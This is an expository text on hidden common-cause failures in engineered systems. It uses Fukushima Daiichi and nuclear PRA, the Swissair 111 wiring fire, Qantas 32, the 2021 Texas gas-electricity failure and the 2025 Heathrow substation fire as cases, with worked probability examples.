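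The forecast 6% chance in 30 years corresponds to about 2 × 10⁻³ earthquakes a year. If only one in ten of them (an invented fraction) sent enough water over the ground at Units 1 to 4 to stop all cooling, they would add 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year to the CDF, twice the 10⁻⁴ that the IAEA's advisers had suggested as a limit for existing plants. Managers could reasonably have doubted the forecast, but to justify leaving the tsunami out, they would have needed to be very confident that the forecast was wrong.

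The commission that Japan's parliament appointed to investigate the accident was harsher. It reported in 2012 that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that water above ground level could cut off all power to the plant, and it called the accident man-made.

In June 2022, however, Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable for damages, finding that a sea wall based on the 2008 calculation would probably not have kept the water out. The actual earthquake, at magnitude 9.0, was far larger than the forecast one, and its waves came over the eastern side of the site. One of the four judges dissented because the regulator could also have required watertight buildings.

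The dissent is convincing on engineering grounds, because sealing the electrical equipment rooms does not depend on predicting the wave's direction. At the Tokai Daini plant further south, the owner had been raising and sealing a wall around the seawater pumps in response to a newer tsunami forecast. The work was unfinished in March 2011, and one of three diesel generators lost its cooling, but the other two kept running.

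### How one flood disabled several reactors

The earthquake struck at 2.46 pm on 11 March 2011. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running and shut down automatically, while the other three were already out of service for inspection. The shaking cut off outside power, and the diesel generators started as intended. About 50 minutes later a wave some 14 to 15 metres high flooded the site.

| Equipment | Where it stood | What happened |
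|---|---|---|
| Most water-cooled diesel generators | Basements of the turbine buildings | Flooded, or lost their seawater cooling |
| Two air-cooled generators, for Units 2 and 4 | Ground floor of a separate building for spent fuel | Survived, but their switchgear in the basement flooded |
| One air-cooled generator, for Unit 6 | Its own building on higher ground | Kept running |
| High-voltage switchboards for Units 1 to 5 | Mostly in basements | All failed |
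| Batteries for Units 1, 2 and 4 | Low levels of the buildings | Flooded |
| Batteries for Unit 3 | Slightly higher than the others | Lasted more than a day |

TEPCO had added the air-cooled generators in the 1990s. They did not need the seawater pumps, which removed one common cause of failure, but two of the three still depended on switchgear in a basement, and the flood reached it. A generator truck was also of little use, because crews first had to find a switchboard that still worked after the flood.

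The fuel melted in Units 1, 2 and 3, and the accidents made each other worse. At 3.36 pm on 12 March, hydrogen exploded in the Unit 1 building. The debris damaged a power cable that workers had just laid to Unit 2 and the hoses prepared for injecting seawater. On 14 March an explosion at Unit 3 damaged hoses again, along with fire engines, and a valve for venting Unit 2 closed. Hydrogen from Unit 3 had also flowed through shared exhaust pipes into the Unit 4 building, which exploded on 15 March even though its reactor contained no fuel.

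Workers used another shared connection to run power from the surviving Unit 6 generator to Unit 5, and both reactors were safely cooled by 20 March. A government-appointed committee led by the engineer Yotaro Hatamura criticised TEPCO for never preparing for accidents at several reactors at once.

### Why a model of one reactor misses shared causes

A PRA usually covers one reactor and gives its result per reactor-year. The model can include a regional flood or earthquake, but it leaves out the effects of that event on the neighbouring reactor. It may even assume that the neighbouring reactor will be able to help.

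Suppose two copies of the invented two-pump plant, with the pumps in separate rooms, stand beside the same river. Each has a CDF of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ a year without river floods. Once in 100,000 years, the river floods both plants and disables all four pumps, so neither plant can supply the other with water. The flood adds 10⁻⁵ a year to each plant's CDF, which makes the total 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and nearly every core damage accident on the site affects both reactors. If the analysts wrongly assume that a hose from the neighbouring plant would save the core nine times in ten, they add only 10⁻⁶ for the flood and get a total of 2.1 × 10⁻⁶.

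Analysts had produced figures for a real site long before Fukushima. A 1983 PRA of the two-reactor Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, which was then under construction, put each reactor's CDF at 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ a year, as Karl Fleming, one of its analysts, later recounted. The study estimated 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ accidents a year that would damage one core and 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ that would damage both. So if one reactor had an accident, the chance that the other would too was

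3.2 × 10⁻⁵ / 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 14%.

If accidents at the two reactors were independent, the chance of both happening in the same year would be about 5 × 10⁻⁸, roughly 600 times lower than the study's figure. Few later PRAs followed the study's example, partly because regulators set their targets for each reactor separately.

Schroer and Modarres (2013), in *An Event Classification Schema for Evaluating Site Risk in a Multi-Unit Nuclear Power Plant Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, suggested finding links between reactors by looking at initiating events, shared equipment, identical parts, location, operators and organisation. They applied this scheme to reports that American plants sent to the NRC between 2000 and 2011, and found that about 9% of the reports involved more than one reactor. Most such events are minor, so this figure is not the share of severe accidents that would spread, but it shows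 that links between reactors are common.

The NRC's Level 3 project also models fires, earthquakes and high winds at its two-reactor site. The NRC plans to combine these with accidents in the spent fuel pools and storage casks to estimate the risk for the whole site. A separate version of the model includes the portable pumps and generators that American operators bought after Fukushima. This equipment helps most if crews can still reach it and connect it at both reactors, which a shared cause could prevent.

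### Earthquakes followed by fires and floods

One hazard can cause another, as when an earthquake breaks a pipe. Two hazards can also have the same cause, as when a storm brings both high water and lightning, or occur together by chance. ASAMPSA_E, a European research project that ended in 2016, listed 73 natural and 24 man-made external hazards and charted which of them could be connected. Analysts can use the chart to find combinations worth studying without examining every possible pair.

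An earthquake had already caused several linked failures at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in Japan in July 2007. It set fire to a transformer at Unit 3 and broke underground fire-water pipes, leaving firefighters with too little water. Some of the water from the broken pipes ran into the basement of Unit 1. None of the reactors suffered core damage. A model that treated the fire, the flood and the loss of firefighting water as independent events would have given the combination a negligible probability.

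In 2018, EPRI published a method for analyzing fires and internal floods caused by earthquakes. Analysts start from the lists in their existing fire and flood studies and walk through the plant again, looking for tanks, pipes and electrical cabinets that might break or ignite in an earthquake. For each one that could damage important equipment, they estimate the probability of failure at different strengths of shaking. They also have to reconsider what people can do, since an earthquake may block corridors and disable alarms and sprinklers.

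The two-pump plant shows why the connection matters. Suppose a strong earthquake happens once in 1,000 years and the washroom pipe bursts by itself once in 10,000 years. If they are unrelated, both will happen on the same day about

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ / 365 ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ times a year.

Any analyst would screen that out. Now suppose that one strong earthquake in twenty breaks the pipe, and that after an earthquake the operators fail to shut off the water in one case in five, instead of one in a hundred. Water running under the door then disables both pumps

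10⁻³ × 0.05 × 0.2 = 10⁻⁵ times a year.

That is about nine times the rest of the plant's CDF, and ten times the contribution from floods under the door without an earthquake.

Estimating the probabilities is harder than listing the combinations. *A computational risk assessment approach* (2019), by researchers at Ohio State University and Idaho National Laboratory, criticises how heavily the usual methods for external hazards rely on specialists' judgement. It proposes simulating the physical effects of earthquakes and floods and feeding the results into the PRA. A simulation can improve the estimate of where the water goes, but analysts still have to choose which walls, doors and pipes to include.

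### Does the accident record show that PRA totals are too low?

Shortly after the tsunami, the physicist M. V. Ramana (2011) argued in *Beyond Our Imagination* that severe accidents had been much more frequent than PRAs predicted. He attributed this to the difficulty of anticipating every way an accident can happen, especially when one cause disables several safety systems.

The basic calculation is short. By March 2011, commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years worldwide. Five of them had suffered severe core damage: Three Mile Island Unit 2 in 1979, Chernobyl Unit 4 in 1986 and the three at Fukushima. That gives

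5 / 14,500 ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year.

Core damage at the three Fukushima reactors had a shared cause, so it is better to count it as one event when testing a prediction. This gives three events in 14,500 reactor-years, or 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with a 90% confidence interval from 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.3 × 10⁻⁴. The next table shows how likely three or more events would be for different values of the average CDF if the events were independent.

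| Average CDF (per year) | For comparison | Expected events | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | A common target for new reactors | 0.15 | 0.05% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | 0.7 | 4% |
| 10⁻⁴ | Suggested limit for existing reactors | 1.5 | 18% |
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | Oconee PRA, 1984, all hazards | 3.6 | 70% |

The record is therefore strong evidence against a worldwide average of 10⁻⁵, and weaker evidence against 5 × 10⁻⁵. It fits well with the Oconee PRA, which included floods, fires and earthquakes. This supports Ramana's criticism of low totals, but not a claim that every PRA's figure is too low.

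Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) took a different approach in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*. They collected over 170 nuclear accidents and incidents of all kinds and compared their costs. Events costing more than 20 million dollars had become rarer, falling to about 0.003 per reactor-year after Chernobyl, or just over one a year worldwide. But a few events were enormously expensive. The authors described the costs with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event costs more than x is

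P(cost > x) = (x / x₀)^(−α),

where x₀ is the smallest cost in the distribution and α, which they put at 0.5 to 0.6, sets how quickly large costs become rare. A rough version of their calculation uses 1.2 events a year, x₀ = 20 million dollars and their cost of about 166 billion dollars for Fukushima. With α = 0.55, one event in about 140 would cost at least as much as Fukushima. That means one such event every 120 years or so, and an even chance of one within about 80 years. The authors' own models gave an even chance within 60 to 150 years.

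This method uses far more data than three core damage accidents provide, but it depends on extending a curve from small incidents to disasters. With α at 0.5 instead of 0.6, the rough calculation gives an even chance within about 50 years instead of 130. The costs also include evacuation, cleanup and lost electricity, so they do not measure core damage directly. The analysis could not yet include the effect of safety improvements made after Fukushima.

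Defenders of PRA reply that the reactors in the record are too different to average. Chernobyl had an unusual design and no Western-style containment building. Without it, the record has two events in about 14,000 reactor-years. If the average CDF were 5 × 10⁻⁵, the chance of two or more events would be 16%, so the record would not be very surprising. At 10⁻⁵, the chance would still be only 0.9%.

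The sample is also small, and rates calculated just after an accident tend to be too high, as the first estimate from Browns Ferry was. Since March 2011 the world's reactors have run for about 6,000 more reactor-years without another core damage accident. Including those years lowers the rate to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, with an interval from 4 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.8 × 10⁻⁴, which now includes the Reactor Safety Study's figure.

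Operators have also made their plants safer. They introduced new procedures and training after Three Mile Island, and added flood defences and portable equipment after Fukushima. The accident-free period since 2011 is still too short to show how much these changes have helped, because even at the old rate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year there would be a 28% chance of no accident in 6,000 reactor-years.

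In *Disowning Fukushima*, the sociologist John Downer (2014) found that after an accident, experts protect the credibility of risk assessment by arguing that the calculation was not really wrong, that it applied to a different kind of plant, that people had broken the rules, or that engineers have since fixed the problem. Each of these arguments can be true, but Downer objects that if experts accept them after every accident, no accident can count against the method.

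The record would look much the same if 19 reactors in 20 had a CDF of 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year and one in 20 had 4 × 10⁻³, since the average would be 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. Most PRAs could then be about right while a few were wrong by a factor of hundreds. But defenders of PRA can answer the objection this way only if they can identify the dangerous plants in advance. TEPCO could not have identified Fukushima Daiichi from its PRAs, because they did not include tsunamis, and the dam failure rate in Oconee's PRA was too low by a factor of about ten.

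## Swissair 111 and the search for shared-space hazards in aircraft

At Fukushima Daiichi, two generators survived the flood but were useless because their switchgear was in a flooded basement. Aircraft designers have even less room to keep systems apart, since cables, air ducts and insulation must share the same narrow spaces. On 2 September 1998, a fire in one of these spaces caused Swissair flight 111, an MD-11 airliner flying from New York to Geneva, to crash into the sea off Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people on board.

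The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB) investigated the Swissair 111 crash for more than four years. Its *Air transportation safety investigation report A98H0003* covers the fire and the approval of an entertainment system whose cables ran through the area where the fire probably started.

### How the entertainment network won approval

A year before the crash, Swissair had the aircraft fitted with a network that offered films, games and gambling on a touch screen at each seat. It hired Interactive Flight Technologies to supply and install the system. That company subcontracted much of the work to Hollingsead International, which hired Santa Barbara Aerospace to certify the system. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised Santa Barbara Aerospace to approve such modifications on its behalf. Santa Barbara Aerospace was three contracts away from the airline and relied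 mainly on Hollingsead's documents.

Santa Barbara Aerospace classed the network as "non-essential, non-required", which allowed engineers to assess its safety by judgement and past experience, without calculating probabilities. They tested whether the network interfered with other electronics and what happened when it failed. No rule required them to test whether the pilots could turn it off in an emergency.

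The company also told the FAA that the network would not add to the pilots' workload. Only the FAA's specialists had the authority to decide that, but they accepted the company's statement. The TSB thought the label had probably made everyone involved less careful.

### Why the crew's switch left the network on

The MD-11's designers had connected non-essential cabin equipment to eight cabin buses, which are supply lines that each power several devices. A single CABIN BUS switch in the cockpit cut power to all eight. Using this switch was the first step on Swissair's checklist for smoke of unknown origin, because the pilots could then see whether the smoke stopped.

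Early designs powered the entertainment network from the cabin buses. Those buses could not supply enough power for the planned 257 seats, so Hollingsead took most of the power from another supply, AC Bus 2, which the CABIN BUS switch did not control. Santa Barbara Aerospace never updated its letter to the FAA to include the change. Swissair later limited the network to first and business class, 61 seats on this aircraft, but the connection to AC Bus 2 stayed.

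A relay linked to the CABIN BUS switch would have solved the problem, and new instructions in the flight manual would have helped. Nobody provided either, and the pilots probably did not know that the network would stay on. A small circuit breaker in the cockpit could stop power from reaching the seats, but the 115-volt cables above the ceiling would still have been live.

The FAA's later review found that the installers had not considered the aircraft's electrical design concept, according to FlightGlobal's *Swissair crash*. The network's power connection was easy to miss even after the accident. TSB's *Supporting technical information A98H0003* notes that the FAA had to correct its earlier finding about where the network got its power.

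The FAA surveyed other airlines' entertainment systems and found that crews could not cut the power to about one in ten without affecting essential equipment. It issued 18 orders requiring changes. One of them, *Airworthiness Directives; Boeing Model 767–300 Series Airplanes* (2001), warned that crews might be unable to control smoke in the cockpit or cabin.

On Swissair 111, however, the pilots used the switch about 13 minutes after they first noticed a smell, when the fire was already well established. The TSB found no link between the choice of power supply and the start or spread of the fire.

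### How the fire spread

The fire probably started above the right rear of the cockpit ceiling. The insulation blankets there had a thin cover of metallised plastic (polyethylene terephthalate, or PET). This material had passed the Bunsen burner test required for certification, but later tests showed that a small electrical arc could ignite it.

A small flame spread along the blankets and through a gap at the top of the cockpit's rear wall. Air currents carried most of the smoke away from the pilots. They smelled something and briefly saw a little smoke, which they thought came from the air conditioning. The space had no smoke detectors, and no regulation required any. In *Swissair 111*, Steenblik (2003) quotes the lead investigator as saying that nothing in the pilots' training would have warned them about the flammable material above the ceiling.

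As the fire grew, it destroyed silicone caps on the air-conditioning ducts, and the escaping air fed the flames. Turning off the cabin buses then stopped the fans that had been drawing air towards the back of the aircraft. The airflow reversed and carried hot gases towards the cockpit. The barrier between the two areas probably failed soon afterwards.

| Time after the first smell | Event |
|---|---|
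| 3 min 37 s | Pilots report smoke and ask to divert |
| 13 min 7 s | Pilots turn off the cabin buses |
| 13 min 31 s | Autopilot disconnects and other systems begin to fail |
| 14 min 4 s | Pilots declare an emergency |
| 15 min 3 s | Flight recorders stop |
| 20 min 40 s | Aircraft hits the water |

Heat tripped circuit breakers and damaged cables above and behind the pilots. Six important power cables ran close together near the overhead switch panel, and the fire damaged at least one of them. The pilots lost most of their main flight displays and had to rely at least partly on small standby instruments, at night and in thick smoke.

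Better separation of the cables would probably not have saved the aircraft. The TSB judged that the pilots could have kept control even without all six power cables, and that the heat and smoke mattered more than the failed systems. It also calculated that the aircraft could not have reached Halifax airport in time even with an immediate emergency descent. Insulation that did not burn would have been far more effective than separating the cables.

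### What the Board could conclude about the first arc

The TSB concluded that the fire most likely began when an electrical arc ignited the insulation. Investigators recovered 20 pieces of cable and wire with arc damage, eight of them from the entertainment network. One of those eight had an arc mark that investigators could place in the area where the fire probably started.

They thought it unlikely that the fire itself had caused this mark. A fire hot enough to melt the insulation on that wire should also have exposed some of the five wires beside it, but none of those had arced there. The Board therefore thought the mark was probably associated with the start of the fire.

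Investigators could not conclude that this was the first arc. At least one other wire was probably involved, but they could not tell whether the additional wiring belonged to the entertainment network, the original aircraft or both. They had not identified all the wires from the area and could not determine how the insulation had been damaged or what the wire had touched. CBS News' *No Chance In '98 Swissair Crash* went further, reporting that the spark had "most likely" started in the network's wiring.

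The circuit breakers did not prevent the fire. An ordinary breaker trips when the current stays too high for too long, but an arc can ignite nearby material without lasting long enough to trip the breaker. Two of the network's cables had arced without tripping their breakers.

### Severity classes and the one-in-a-billion target

Aircraft safety assessment begins with the functions of each system. Engineers ask what would happen if a function failed or worked incorrectly, and classify the result by severity. The next table lists the classes now in general use. American guidance in 1998 used fewer classes but the same principle.

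| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience for passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³, with no calculation required |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins or much more work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to work reliably | 10⁻⁷ |
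| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹, and never from a single failure |

The 10⁻⁹ target comes from older accident records. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these accidents came from system failures. Regulators wanted new designs to be no worse, and they assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions:

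10⁻⁶ × 0.1 / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The figure of 100 is an arbitrary guess at how many catastrophic conditions the list will contain. If a design has others that nobody identified, every listed condition can meet the target while the aircraft as a whole misses it.

Classifying systems by function makes sense because it lets engineers spend most of their time on the functions that keep an aircraft flying. But an entertainment system's function gets the lowest or second-lowest class, because losing it only leaves passengers without films. The assessment can then stop before anyone considers where the system's cables run or what else shares its power supply. Analysts would make a similar mistake in a nuclear PRA if they screened out the washroom pipe because the plant can run without washrooms.

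The TSB recommended some quantitative analysis of every system added to an aircraft through this kind of modification, to check that it works with emergency procedures. Quantitative analysis may not be the best remedy for the Swissair problem, since an engineer could have found it by tracing the network's power supply on a wiring diagram and comparing it with the smoke checklist. A compulsory analysis might still have prompted someone to do this.

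### Three checks for hidden dependence

Aircraft engineers use three methods to look for common causes of failure that a fault tree may miss. The American standards body SAE described them in its 1996 guidelines, ARP4761, which it revised in December 2023 as *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft*.

A hypothetical equipment bay shows what each method adds. Two flight-control computers sit side by side below the cabin floor, and losing both would be catastrophic. Each fails on average once in 100,000 flight hours. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both in a one-hour flight is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is below the target.

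In **zonal safety analysis**, engineers examine the aircraft one area at a time. They study the drawings and then inspect the aircraft, much like analysts on a walkdown of a nuclear plant. They look for equipment that could damage its neighbours and for places where maintenance could cause harm. In this bay, they find an entertainment cable rubbing against a metal bracket behind the computers. If the cable arcs once in 10 million flight hours, and one arc in ten starts a fire that disables both computers, this adds 10⁻⁸ per hour to the failure rate, which is ten times the target. The design would also break the rule against single failures, no matter how rare the arc is.

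**Particular risks analysis** starts with a specific event outside the systems under study and follows its effects across the aircraft. Jama Software's *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure* gives fire, lightning and a burst engine rotor as examples. Suppose the bay is in line with an engine turbine that bursts once in 10 million flight hours, and one burst in 50 sends a fragment through both computers. This adds 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour to the rate of losing both computers.

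**Common mode analysis** checks whether equipment that should fail independently shares a weakness, such as a software error, a manufacturing defect or a maintenance mistake. If a computer fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and one failure in 100 has a cause that also disables the other computer, this adds 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ per hour to the rate of losing both.

| Source of the result | Chance of losing both computers (per flight hour) |
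|---|---|
| Independent failures | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Arc in the same bay | 10⁻⁸ |
| Turbine fragment | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Shared weakness | 10⁻⁷ |
| Total | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The total is about 1,100 times the result for independent failures. Moving one computer to a bay far from the other and out of line with the turbine could keep the arc or the fragment from disabling both, but the computers would still share the same weakness. They would meet the target only if fewer than one failure in 10,000 had a shared cause. No realistic test programme could demonstrate such a low proportion, so designers may use different hardware or software in the two computers and argue that these differences make shared failures sufficiently rare.

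The 2023 revision keeps the three methods and adds guidance on assessing the aircraft as a whole and on cascading effects, in which the failure of one system disrupts others that depend on it.

These checks might have found some of the hazards on Swissair 111, but probably not all. A zonal inspection could have spotted a chafed cable, but only on the aircraft that the engineers examined. The routes and fastenings of the entertainment wiring varied among the 15 Swissair MD-11s that the TSB examined. The TSB's *Associated links (A98H0003)* also notes faults in the aircraft's original wiring.

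A study of fire as a particular risk would have depended on whether engineers thought the insulation could burn, and the insulation had passed its official test. TSB's *Recommendation A01-04* adds that safety analyses typically did not consider how systems would fail in a fire, which is how the duct caps went unnoticed. The CABIN BUS switch would leave the network on even if everything worked as its designers intended, which is a different problem from a shared space or a shared defect.

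### Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010 a Qantas Airbus A380 left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people on board. At about 7,000 feet, a turbine disc in engine 2, the inner engine on the left wing, broke apart. *Uncontained Failure* (Lacagnina, 2013) traces the failure to a badly machined oil pipe, which cracked and leaked until the oil caught fire. Pieces of the disc went through the wing, tore open a fuel tank and cut large bundles of wires.

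The crew landed safely back in Singapore less than two hours after take-off, and nobody on board was hurt. The ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, describes significant damage to the structure and systems. The main effects were these:

| System | What the crew lost | What still worked |
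|---|---|---|
| Hydraulics | One of two main circuits | The circuit that used the right-hand engines |
| Electrical power | Two of four main AC buses | The two buses that used the right-hand engines |
| Flight controls | Slats, some ailerons and spoilers, and some automatic protections | Enough control surfaces to fly and land |
| Fuel | Fuel from leaking tanks, and the ability to dump fuel or move it between tanks | Supply to the three remaining engines |
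| Landing gear and brakes | Normal lowering of the gear and some anti-skid braking | Lowering by gravity, and braking on the other wheels |
| Engine 1 | The means of shutting it down | Thrust during the flight |

Certification rules treat a burst disc differently from most failures because no practical engine casing can reliably contain one. Designers assume that a disc will burst and try to limit the damage. Under the guidance for the A380, they had to consider a fragment one-third the size of the disc, flying out within three degrees of the disc's plane and cutting through everything in its path. The chance of such a fragment causing a catastrophe had to be no more than 1 in 20. For some duplicated systems, designers also had to consider three such fragments flying in random directions, with a limit of 1 in 10.

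These limits are much looser than the usual target. At the hypothetical rate of one burst in 10 million flight hours, a 1-in-20 chance of catastrophe gives 5 × 10⁻⁹ catastrophes per flight hour, five times the limit for an ordinary catastrophic failure.

The A380 stayed flyable mainly because its systems were separated. The right-hand engines supplied a second hydraulic circuit and half the main electrical buses, and flight-control signals had several routes. Five pilots were in the cockpit, including two for a routine check, so they could divide up the dozens of fault messages.

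Separating the wires did not protect the controls that should have shut down engine 1. The wires followed two routes, one through the wing and another through the fairing where the wing meets the fuselage, but different fragments cut the wires on both. The engine kept running for about three hours after landing, until firefighters stopped it with foam. It was also lucky that a brief fire inside a damaged fuel tank went out by itself.

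Qantas 32 is therefore good evidence that a particular risks analysis can lead to a tougher aircraft, but one safe landing cannot show whether the chance of catastrophe was below 1 in 20. ATSB (2013) saw a weakness in the existing standards and recommended that American and European regulators use the accident to improve their guidance on burst rotors.

### Wiring rules since Swissair 111

Swissair disabled its entertainment networks within two months of the crash and later removed them. It also began modifying its MD-11s. The changes included installing smoke detectors, cameras and fire extinguishing equipment above the cockpit, and moving the left and right power wires to opposite sides of the cockpit.

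In September 2000 the FAA issued guidance that entertainment systems should not share an electrical bus with equipment an aircraft needs to keep flying and land safely. The guidance stated that no regulation directly prohibited such a connection. It also called for a way to cut power to the entertainment system without relying only on circuit breakers.

In 2000 the FAA ordered airlines to remove the metallised PET insulation, and in 2003 it adopted a tougher fire test for new insulation. Around two-thirds of the in-use insulation materials it had sampled failed the new test. The TSB worried that many of the failing materials would stay in service for decades, because the FAA was not planning to require airlines to remove them all.

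In 2007 the FAA went further and started to treat wiring as a system of its own. Its rules for new designs require enough distance between wires and other systems, or an equivalent barrier, to prevent a wiring failure from creating a hazard. Engineers must consider physical damage, such as arcing, as well as the loss of whatever the wire supplies. Even the wiring of an entertainment system has to meet the standard for catastrophic failures if an arc in it could bring down the aircraft. For existing large airliners, the FAA required new inspection and maintenance programmes for wiring, but did not require owners to move the original wires.

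In August 2024 the FAA also revised its general rule on system safety, bringing it closer to the European one. Under the revised rule, equipment that an aircraft does not need must not reduce safety or interfere with required systems, whether or not it is working normally. The rule also limits designs in which one failure can remain hidden until a second one causes a catastrophe.

In 2001 the TSB recommended that regulators require realistic tests of how wires fail and assess whether systems could make a fire worse. It rated the responses to both recommendations fully satisfactory only in March 2023, according to its pages on wire testing and fire-induced failures.

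## Gas and electricity in Texas, 2021, and the Heathrow power loss, 2025

In energy supply, connected systems often belong to different companies, each with its own engineers and records, so dependencies can be harder to trace than a cable between two aircraft systems. In February 2021, a failure in Texas spread back and forth between gas producers and the electricity grid. In March 2025, a fire at a substation in west London closed Heathrow Airport, which depended on the substation but did not own it.

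### How the Texas loop worked

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the grid that serves most of the state. Many of its power stations burn gas, and many of the wells and plants that supply the gas need electricity. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, investigated the blackouts together. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) describes a failure with five steps:

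1. Cold weather froze instruments, valves and wind-turbine blades at power stations. It also froze gas wells, and icy roads kept crews from reaching them.
2. Gas production in Texas fell to 70% below its January average at the worst point, and many gas-fired stations ran short of fuel.
3. Demand for electricity reached a winter record on the evening of 14 February. Soon after midnight, the stations still running could not meet it.
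4. ERCOT ordered load shedding, in which local power companies cut off some customers to keep the rest of the grid working.
5. Some of those customers were gas wells and processing plants. Without power they supplied less gas, so the power stations had even less fuel.

ERCOT had to cut power to some customers because when demand exceeds generation, the grid's frequency falls and generators disconnect to avoid damage. At one point the operators had nine minutes to prevent the loss of about 17,000 megawatts (MW) of generation, which could have blacked out the whole grid. They could import only slightly more than 1,000 MW from outside Texas, while a neighbouring grid operator was importing nearly 13,000 MW.

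For more than two days, an average of 34,000 MW of generation, nearly half the record winter demand, was unavailable in Texas. Load shedding lasted almost three days and peaked at 20,000 MW. More than 4.5 million people lost power, and at least 210 died. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put the cost to the state's economy at $80 billion to $130 billion.

FERC and NERC counted 4,124 failures, including partial losses of output, at power stations in Texas and neighbouring states. The next table gives the causes as shares of that count, not of the megawatts lost.

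| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Freezing | 44.2% |
| Shortage of gas | 27.3% |
| Problems with other fuels | 4.1% |
| Mechanical and electrical faults, which became more common as temperatures fell | 21% |
| Other | About 3% |

Local power companies keep lists of critical customers, such as hospitals, that they try not to cut off. Most of the gas facilities the investigators surveyed were not on those lists. The state's application form for critical status had excluded "field services", which may have discouraged gas producers from applying. ERCOT did not foresee the problem, because it orders load shedding but the local companies carry it out.

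Investigators of a 2011 freeze had already named load shedding as one of the three main causes of lost gas production. Ten years later, most of the lists used to decide who lost power still did not reflect that finding.

### Why separate studies miss the loop

The dependencies form a small directed graph, in which each arrow means "affects":

- cold → gas wells and plants → gas supply → power stations → electricity supply
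- cold → power stations
- cold → demand for electricity → load shedding
- electricity supply → load shedding → gas wells and plants

The last line leads back to the gas wells in the first, closing the loop. Electricity planners who treat the gas supply as fixed leave out one link in this loop, as do gas planners who assume their equipment will always have power. Each group can then analyse its own system correctly without finding the loop.

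An invented region shows how much this can matter. Cold weather directly stops 100 MW of its generation, and the resulting gas shortage stops another 200 MW. The region has no spare capacity, so operators cut off 1 MW of demand for every megawatt of generation lost. For every 100 MW they cut off, gas facilities lose enough power to stop another 20 MW of generation. The first 300 MW of losses therefore causes another 60 MW, then 12 MW, and so on:

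300 + 60 + 12 + … = 300 / (1 − 0.2) = 375 MW.

| What the analysts assume | Generation lost |
|---|---|
| Gas supply stays normal | 100 MW |
| Cold reduces the gas supply, but gas facilities keep their power | 300 MW |
| Load shedding also cuts off gas facilities | 375 MW |

Even if the gas company gives the grid operator a perfect forecast of frozen wells, the operator will underestimate the losses by 75 MW. Moving the gas facilities to circuits that stay on would prevent those extra losses without any new power stations.

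In Texas the loop was probably weaker than in this example. According to FERC and NERC, loss of power caused 23.5% of the fall in gas production (another passage of their report gives 21.5%). Gas shortages caused 27.3% of power station failures, so loss of power to gas facilities would account for 0.235 × 0.273 ≈ 0.064, or about 6% of all failures. This estimate is rough because it assumes that gas shortages at power stations rose in proportion to lost production. It also includes gas facilities that lost power because of storm damage, which FERC and NERC could not separate from those cut off by load shedding. The share in Texas alone could be higher, since ERCOT shed far more load than its neighbours.

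The timing also shows that the loop did not start the crisis. Of the gas-fired units that had fuel shortages, 60% had failed or lost output before any load shedding began. Better protection against cold would have helped more than better lists of critical customers. Of the failures caused by freezing, 81% happened at temperatures above the minimum for which the owners said their units were designed.

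### The substation that supplied Heathrow

National Grid Electricity Transmission owns the high-voltage substation at North Hyde, where three large transformers reduced the voltage for local networks. The government and the energy regulator, Ofgem, asked the National Energy System Operator (NESO) to investigate the fire there. NESO balances supply and demand on Britain's grid.

In July 2018, an oil sample showed high moisture in a bushing, an insulated connector on one of the transformers. Under National Grid's guidance, such a reading meant "an imminent fault" and the bushing should be replaced. Staff recorded the reading but did not act on it, according to NESO's *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025). National Grid postponed basic maintenance on the transformer several times between 2021 and 2025. That maintenance did not include sampling the bushings, but NESO thought that taking the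 transformer out of service could have given staff a chance to sample them.

A 2022 review found that the site's fire suppression system was also out of order, and an inspection in July 2024 found that it still did not work. National Grid handled equipment faults, maintenance and fire protection through separate processes. It had not assessed how these problems together affected the risk of losing the whole site.

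The transformer caught fire at 11.21 pm on 20 March 2025, most likely because moisture caused a short circuit in the bushing. The third transformer, which was on standby, took over automatically. It stood more than 30 metres away, and the fire did not damage it. But it shared a circuit with the second transformer, which was beside the fire. After 28 minutes, the second transformer's protection system disconnected that circuit, and the site lost both remaining transformers. As with the surviving generators at Fukushima, physical separation did not help because the equipment shared an electrical connection.

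The substation fire cut power to 71,655 homes and businesses and to one of Heathrow's three supply points. Backup generators kept the runway systems working, but some terminals and shared systems lost power, and the airport closed. Cedrec's *Heathrow substation fire blamed on preventable safety failures* (2025) reports more than 1,300 cancelled flights and a formal Ofgem investigation of National Grid.

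### What the network owner and the airport knew

National Grid, the local network company and NESO knew that North Hyde supplied Heathrow. They told the investigation that they had not known how losing one supply point would affect the airport, and no rule required them to find out.

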